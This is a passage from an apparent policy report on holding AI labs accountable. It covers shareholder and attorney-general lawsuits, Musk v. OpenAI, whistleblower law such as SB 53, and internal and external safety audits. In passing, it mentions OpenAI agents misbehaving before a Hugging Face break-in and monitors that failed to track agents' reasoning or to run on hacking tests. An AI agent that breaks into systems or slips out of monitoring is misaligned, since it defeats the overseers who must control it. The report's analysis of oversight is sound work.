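Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust is a good governance body and "not an AI safety body" matters most here. Trustees with experience in economics, law or global health are well placed to notice dishonesty, reckless spending or a chief executive who hides things from the board. They are less able to tell the founders that an honest, carefully argued safety case is wrong. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not AI researchers either, although Narasimhan's industry has long dealt with regulators who refuse to approve products when the evidence is weak. The trustees could hire experts or, if the nominating committee accepted their choice, elect a technical director to the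 empty seat.

*What should I say publicly about accountability*, a post by a business ethics professor, calls the trust the best remaining mechanism for holding an AI lab's leaders to their mission. The professor admits that this is faint praise, and wants Anthropic to preserve the trust's full powers now that the founders have so many votes. Letting the trust fill the seventh seat without the committee's consent would do more to preserve those powers than any new statement of purpose. The founders and employees could perhaps still abolish the trust, but they would have to do it openly, in a vote.

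## Who can take a lab to court for neglecting safety?

If Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit don't use their powers, someone else may be able to sue. But US courts only hear cases brought by people with a particular legal stake, such as shareholders, state attorneys general, some donors and people injured by a product. Someone who fears that a lab's next model will cause a disaster normally has no claim.

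### Shareholders and the duty to monitor

A shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money won goes to the company. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, shareholders who think a board neglected safety usually rely on the Caremark rule, named after a 1996 case. Directors break it if they fail to set up a reasonable system for learning about serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings (Debevoise, *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims*, 2026). The plaintiffs must show bad faith, not just carelessness, meaning that the directors knew "they were not doing their jobs" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2019).

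The Delaware Supreme Court gave an example of such bad faith in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria. Many customers fell ill, three died, and the company recalled all its products (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety (Willkie, *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand*, 2019). The directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations, but the court answered that compliance did not show the board itself was monitoring food safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). The judges unanimously let the case continue without deciding whether the directors were liable. They repeated that such claims are hard to plead and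 harder to prove.

Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument after the two 737 MAX crashes, and their case survived for a similar reason. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The directors settled for $237.5 million, the largest cash settlement of a Caremark case in a Delaware court at the time, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser. AP's *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that insurers paid the money to Boeing. The directors were fully insured, so they lost little money themselves. The victims' families received nothing from the settlement because the suit was about Boeing's losses.

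The settlement probably did more good by changing how Boeing's board worked. Boeing agreed to appoint a new director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. It also agreed to set up an ombudsperson for the engineers who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, according to The Columbian. Safety became an item at every board meeting.

These changes later protected the directors. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. They listed 95 pages of warnings that the board had received about manufacturing. A Delaware court dismissed the case in August 2026. It held that a report counts as a warning sign only if it reaches the directors and clearly signals illegality or serious damage to the company. The directors must also have consciously ignored it, and the harm must be closely connected to it. The shareholders also argued that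 the board had kept production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. The court found that this was not bad faith, since nobody had alleged that the targets broke the law.

AI labs would probably benefit from this ruling. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so a shareholder could hardly argue that either company lacks a reporting system. To sue over the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI shareholder would have to show that the warnings of May and June reached the directors and that they chose to ignore them. When a board has a reporting system, the directors have a stronger defence if a failure lower down kept bad news from them. A board that knowingly approved a hurried launch schedule would also have a good defence, as long as the schedule was legal.

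### Who can enforce a public benefit

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance profit against the public benefit, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce this duty. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

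At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two per cent of that is $26 billion, but because Anthropic is listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, about 20,600 shares at that day's closing price. A pension fund could easily hold that much. OpenAI is unlisted, so at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking, plaintiffs would need $25 billion of stock. Only its largest investors, or many small ones acting together, could sue. When OpenAI lists its shares, the minimum will fall to $2 million.

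Plaintiffs then face a harder obstacle, the legal test itself. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board that read the safety report and released the model anyway would nearly always pass. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so the billions of dollars in stock that Anthropic's founders hold would not disqualify them. Even if the plaintiffs won, the directors would probably not have to pay damages, because Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for failures that are neither disloyal nor in bad faith. A failure to balance competing interests counts as such a failure unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's charter says otherwise.

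An investor could also use the balancing duty to argue that the board gave up too much profit for safety. Judges have very few cases to guide them either way, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a PBC up for sale need not accept the highest reasonable price. The ruling protects directors who want to put the mission first but doesn't require any director to do so.

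OpenAI's rule that directors may weigh only the mission in safety decisions would give a plaintiff a firmer basis for a claim. The OpenAI Foundation has the most reason to sue, and its 26% of the shares easily meets the minimum stake required. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board it would be suing.

### Attorneys general

State attorneys general don't need to own shares to sue. They can sue a charity's directors for departing from its purpose and ask a court to make them return to it. California and Delaware had this power over OpenAI in 2025, which is why the company negotiated with them before it restructured. Anthropic has no charity above it, so an attorney general would have to use the laws that apply to any business, such as bans on deceptive or unfair practices. The state would then have to show that the company misled or mistreated people, but not that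 it betrayed its mission. It could win financial penalties and court orders.

Attorneys general can demand documents and compel testimony before they sue, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains, so they depend less than other plaintiffs on what a lab has published. Some are hiring people who understand the technology. In November 2026, New York's attorney general set up a unit for AI cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). But nobody can force an attorney general to sue. Many are elected, so they have more reason to pursue harm to children, which voters already worry about, than a weakness in a lab's tests for biological weapons.

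### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors generally can't sue a charity over how it uses their money, because the law leaves that to the attorney general. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to get around this by arguing that his communications with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust. He alleged that the two men breached the trust by turning OpenAI into a commercial company, that they unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft helped. He wanted up to $150 billion to go to charity, Altman removed and the restructuring reversed, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

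On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed in 2024. The jury found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains. Musk said he had not understood what OpenAI was becoming until 2023. OpenAI replied that he had known far earlier and had once proposed a for-profit structure under his own control.

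The jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it, so OpenAI's win is not evidence that it kept its promises. Musk announced that he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. The appeal that International Business Times described in July as already under way was a different one, brought by Musk's company xAI in a trade-secrets case.

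Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company changes gradually, as OpenAI did between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to show, but one who waited until the harm was obvious might have missed the deadline.

### Injured users

People hurt by a product can sue for damages, but they must generally prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the injury. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) reports that by January 2026, OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.ai faced more than a dozen lawsuits over serious and sometimes fatal harm. The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, according to Fortune. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy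 Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. California sued over the company's AI agents in November.

Causation will often be the hardest thing to prove in the private cases, since a person who harms himself after months of talking to a chatbot may have had other troubles. But the two verdicts against Meta in March 2026 show that juries will sometimes hold a technology company responsible for harm to young users.

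Product lawsuits work best for harms that a lab already has some commercial reason to prevent, because victims of those harms can say what happened and which product was involved. If a lab skips a test for biological weapons and no harm results, no user can sue because nobody has been injured. If a catastrophe follows, the damages may exceed everything the lab owns.

### How lawsuits open a company's files

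A lawsuit can bring out safety evidence even if the plaintiff loses. Once a case survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. Musk lost, but his trial produced much of what the public knows about Altman's 2023 firing. It also revealed that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Evidence from one case can also help in another, and OpenAI has had to hand over testimony from Musk's case to plaintiffs in copyright suits.

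Shareholders can sometimes get documents before they sue. Boeing handed over more than 640,000 pages after shareholders demanded its records, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2022). Delaware amended its law on such demands in 2025, and Debevoise advises companies that formal board papers matter more than ever.

Lawyers therefore advise directors to keep a detailed record of the board's discussions, which protects them from a Caremark claim, but warn engineers to be careful what they write, because a frank email can help an injured user's lawsuit. A company that followed both pieces of advice would keep careful minutes of its board meetings and few records of its testers' concerns. Plaintiffs may also agree to keep documents confidential as part of a settlement, which keeps that evidence from the public.

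### When one person controls the votes

At some companies, shareholders have little hope of changing anything even if they win in court. Google and Facebook gave their founders shares with extra votes before going public, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* notes. Shareholders could still sue both companies in Delaware. But a founder who holds most of the votes chooses the directors who carry out a settlement, and can replace them once the court stops overseeing it.

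A controlling founder may also change where and how shareholders can sue. After a man with nine Tesla shares persuaded a Delaware court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, Tesla moved its registration to Texas and limited lawsuits to large shareholders. An appeal later restored the package. Musk once said he wanted enough control to steer Tesla, but not so much that he couldn't be thrown out if he went crazy.

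Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Before the listing, he held 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, according to *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*, a Reuters story in The Standard, and only he can dismiss himself. SpaceX uses a Texas provision that blocks suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock. The company was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, so shareholders would together need almost $60 billion of stock to sue.

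SpaceX also sends most disputes with shareholders to arbitration and bans class actions (Mondaq, *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC’s New Shareholder Arbitration Policy*). Arbitration is usually private, so even a shareholder who won might not make any documents public. No court has yet tested these rules. Lawyers expect someone to challenge them and think they could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations (Jarvis, 2026, *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*).

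Founder control does not stop an attorney general or an injured user from suing. It may make damages more effective, because Musk would bear more than a third of any loss in SpaceX's value.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years asking for a separate legal structure, possibly one used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had nobody to appeal to, because DeepMind had no outside shareholders who could sue and was not a charity that an attorney general could defend.

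### AI Now's proposals

Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, a summary of her report for the AI Now Institute, predicts that going public will further weaken labs' incentives to put their mission above profit. But she also sees two new ways to hold labs to that mission: shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies.

Activists can do little about founders who control the votes. A shareholder proposal at Tesla won 49% of the vote in November 2025, but a proposal with the same support would have no effect at SpaceX. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so activists there would have to persuade or embarrass them.

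Securities law is more promising because it does not depend on votes. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it tested every model for a certain danger, and they later learned that it had skipped the test before a major launch. If the shares fell by 5%, investors would have lost about $65 billion and could sue for compensation. They would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, but they would have to prove that the statement was false and important to investors and, in most cases, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

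However, such a suit punishes a company for misleading investors, and a lab can avoid it by promising less. Anthropic's prospectus already warns of risks as severe as human extinction. A lab that openly told shareholders it would lower its safeguards to keep up with a rival would not have misled them. Any compensation would also go to investors, not to the people the model endangered.

Fried and Reiter warn that mission guardians may do too much, which is also a reason to be cautious about strong enforcement. After its long fight with the directors of Ben & Jerry's, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, so those directors can no longer impose costs on it. A judge is less likely to go too far, because she hears both sides and a higher court can correct her. But she would still have to decide what benefits humanity, and a lab could argue that a fast release benefits humanity by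 keeping the lab ahead of a less careful rival.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, a requirement that would be easier for a court to check. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so the law would matter most for companies that don't. Directors would find it harder to say that nobody had told them about a danger. But after the second Boeing ruling, having a committee would also make it harder for shareholders to win if the directors listened to the warning and went ahead.

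## Can employees report safety problems without losing their jobs or shares?

Directors, courts and regulators usually learn that a lab skipped a safety test only if an employee tells them. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when hardly anyone outside the company could have known. But an employee who speaks up risks her salary and often much of her wealth. AI labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned gradually, as they stay. If the company dismisses her, she normally loses her unvested shares. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could apparently lose their vested shares too.

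### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the passage quoted by the blogger Willison, the agreement lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

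*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the agreement. Even if he had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat to take his vested equity, keeping his freedom to speak would have cost him about $200,000 on average. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

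Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat but should have. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained documents that contained the threat and had been signed by Altman and other senior executives. He may have signed without reading the clause, but that would be a poor excuse for not knowing about it.

On 23 May, within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, as Quartz reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered most former employees.

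On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The thirteen argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their models but have little duty to share it. They also argued that confidentiality agreements let employees complain only to the company that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers involved nothing illegal.

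The letter asked labs to accept four principles:

- A lab would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with someone's vested equity.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Staff could also criticise the company openly, as long as they protected its trade secrets.
- A lab would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

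In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and check its efforts to correct them (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting to the regulator. The SEC also offers rewards for reporting securities fraud, so a contract that makes employees give up the reward can discourage them from reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on the right to report and to be paid for it (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

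### Google's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind kept a similar clause in some British contracts for two more years. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who signed such a contract in 2024, says he challenged the clause through a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed. On 21 October he published the clause, and Sofia Liguori, a colleague who had resigned over Google's military work, criticised it on the BBC. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

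Google has since removed the lifelong restriction from new employees' contracts but not from existing ones. British law already cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, including warnings about dangers to health and safety. But an employee may not know this, or may not want to test it in court against Google. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one employee told The Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

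At both companies, publicity achieved within days what private objections had not. Yet whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report privately.

### What the labs promise their staff

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven labs to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. In it, Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Google says its staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated internal channels.

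These policies are weak evidence of whether employees can use them safely. Better evidence would be how many reports each lab received, how it responded, and how many of the people who made the reports still work there.

### The law in late 2026

SB 53, California's disclosure law for the most capable AI models, treats reports of illegal conduct differently from reports of danger. Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. But if the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only "covered" employees who report a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

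The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. This protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European AI Office runs an anonymous channel for reporting them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025, with support from both parties.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | US federal bill (not yet law) |
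|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | All employees for breaches of law; only "covered" employees for lawful dangers | Employees, contractors, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which lawful dangers count | Those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without breaking it | Any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
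| Who may receive the report | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer or an authority; the public as a last resort | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel where employees can report safety problems anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses, according to the text published by FindLaw. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no regular source of such reports.

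However, anonymity may be hard to keep. If only six people knew that the company had skipped a test, managers can probably guess who reported it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not explicitly forbid managers from trying to identify the person. LawAI also criticises the law for not covering contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, or relatives, since in many San Francisco area couples both partners work in AI. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press.

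The federal bill would close several of these gaps. A dismissed worker could get her job back and twice her lost pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*), but the bill offers no reward for reporting. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November 2026 (The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)).

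Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate's 50–46 vote in July to begin debating that bill fell short of the 60 votes needed, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, Grassley will have to propose the protections again.

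*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate House package could replace state safety laws for the most capable models, including California's SB 53. The package's original draft contained its own whistleblower protections. If Congress overrode SB 53 but left those protections out, AI employees could have less protection than they do now.

### An engineer and a skipped test

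Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her employer has released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. No law required the test, and the company had not promised it in its safety framework. She thinks skipping it was dangerous.

Under SB 53, an employee's protection depends first on her job. A member of the safety team is probably a covered employee, but an engineer who builds the chat window and happened to see a test schedule probably isn't. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide which employees are covered.

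She also needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger. This is hard to establish because the company never ran the test that would have shown how dangerous the model is. She would need other evidence, such as an earlier version that nearly reached the risk threshold or a safeguard that testers had already defeated. The federal bill's lower threshold for harm would help, but she would still have to show that her belief was reasonable.

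If the skipped test had checked whether the model could help criminals break into hospital networks, SB 53 would not protect her for reporting the danger, however many patients might die, because the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but not those that a person directs. The federal bill does not exclude attacks directed by a person.

She would be much better protected if the company had promised the test in its framework. Skipping it could then breach SB 53, and she could report it regardless of her role. So when a lab replaces firm promises with vague ones, as OpenAI did in the framework it wrote for regulators, its employees can safely report less.

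In the EU, an employee who reports that her company skipped a safety test could argue that skipping it was illegal, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate serious risks. It is unclear how much the EU's whistleblower directive would help someone employed in California. In Britain or New York, reporting a serious danger to public health or safety can be enough to qualify for legal protection, even if nobody has broken the law.

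SB 53 would not protect her if she told a journalist instead. It also would not protect her if she reported the problem to METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of her company.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI, says that managers told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

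Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies doing. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied in a statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

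The dismissals are documented, but retaliation is not proven. In OpenAI's favour, the researchers had criticised the industry openly for weeks. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But public complaints about AI in general may trouble a company less than detailed conversations with the people investigating it. OpenAI could let an independent person read its investigation without publishing secrets.

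An earlier case is just as hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating. As Sayidali et al. point out, almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and her former coworkers can see that.

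SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation for reports it protects. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can intervene before trial and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up. The three researchers might be able to use these rules for warnings they gave their managers, but probably not for what they told METR.

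The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large lab. A lab has more to fear from an employee's claim for damages and her colleagues' reaction. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs respond to criticism partly because they worry about losing the people they need.

Employees could use this fear more deliberately by organising. US labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that this could include demands about whistleblowing rules or the size of safety teams. The protection weakens when a demand is unrelated to working conditions, but a lab could hardly dismiss dozens of leading researchers at once. However, employees also used this power to help bring Altman back in 2023, and those with valuable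 shares may not always use it for safety.

### Protecting secrets and checking warnings

Some safety evidence has to stay secret, and an employee cannot always tell which details would help an attacker. If a lab could never dismiss anyone who mentioned safety, it could not protect that evidence.

Employees who raise safety concerns can be wrong. An engineer who reports a missing test may not know that another team ran it under a different name, or that the company replaced it with a better one. Suppose 40 employees have worries in a year and four of them are right. If all 40 went to the press, the public would hear 36 false alarms and the company might lose secrets each time, but if they all stayed silent, nobody would deal with the four real dangers.

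Confidential reporting to someone outside the company can avoid both outcomes. The recipient can ask the lab for its test records, hear its explanation and drop the 36 mistaken reports without publishing anything. *A Right to Warn* accepts that employees should use such a channel first, and claims the freedom to go public only while no adequate channel exists or after that channel has failed.

California's system falls short of this. LawAI notes that the state attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has broken no law, and that SB 53 doesn't require the office to keep an employee's identity confidential. The office would also need experts who can judge a technical warning. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for reporting unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower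 Push*.

Whoever receives an employee's warning also has to act quickly. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after rating the model Critical, while SB 53 lets a company wait up to three months before showing the board an employee's warning. An engineer who objects to a launch needs someone who can get an answer from the company before the launch date, but the law doesn't assign anyone to do this.

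## Can audits and disclosure laws bring safety evidence into the open?

An auditor can discover that a lab skipped a safety test even if no employee risks her job to report it, but the auditor might tell only the company's board. A disclosure law requires the lab to inform officials or the public, but it relies mostly on the lab's own account. Audits and disclosure laws are therefore much weaker alone than together.

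### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team checks how well its own company manages risk, and reports to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI labs divide risk management the way most listed companies already do. The people who build and release a model would be responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and legal compliance would help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors would stay out of this work and tell the board whether the other two groups' checks were effective.

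Directors would then have a second source of information. A lab's chief risk officer might tell them that a model is safe enough to release, while the head of internal audit tells them that the tests behind this claim were flawed. Schuett doesn't claim that auditors would have prevented OpenAI's 2023 crisis. But auditors could have asked the joint safety board which parts of GPT-4 it had approved, so the directors would not have had to rely on Altman's account.

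Internal auditors would examine how the lab chooses its tests and which dangers it leaves out. They would attend discussions of the results, because staff who want to launch a model may unintentionally play down a worrying score. They would also interview employees and read documents to check whether the lab follows its safety framework. Such a check in early 2026 might have revealed that OpenAI's monitors did not run on its hacking tests. Employees could also bring warnings to the auditors, since they don't report to the managers concerned and can already see confidential material.

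Schuett expects some resistance to audits because they slow people down and expose their mistakes. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. Senior managers also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Studies of other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be partly because well-run companies hire better auditors.

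When Schuett wrote, none of the leading labs appeared to have an internal audit team. In 2025, most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored still didn't mention one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical choices such as how often to audit and whether to use employees or an outside firm. An outside firm is likely to be more independent, but hiring one increases the number of people who could leak the lab's secrets.

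### What an outside auditor needs to see

Internal auditors work for the company, so the public has little reason to rely on them, however honest they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an external audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a lab's safety and security claims and continually evaluates its models and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to information that isn't public. Most outside assessments don't meet this definition because they rely on public documents and products.

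The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. Anyone can send prompts to a released model and read its responses, which researchers call black-box access. To measure what an attacker could get from the model, the auditor may have to run it without its safeguards. The auditor needs test records to check that the lab ran a particular test, and emails and interviews to check that nobody ignored a warning. Repeating the lab's tests also takes data and computing power, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists alongside access as requirements for audits.

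METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much access matters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work grew to six days over three visits after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they would have based their conclusions on incomplete evidence if they had kept to the original schedule.

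### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A lab can influence an outside evaluation without asking for changes to the report, since it usually chooses its evaluators and need not invite them back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

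Labs have also wanted more direct control over what outside evaluators publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

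Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's answer confirms part of what they said. Its rule is also awkward for the public, which has the least evidence about whether new evaluators are independent. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

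### An experiment with pollution auditors

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the factories no longer chose or paid them.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and sent the results to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

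The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose half of them at random and, with the regulator, changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning the plant.
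- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

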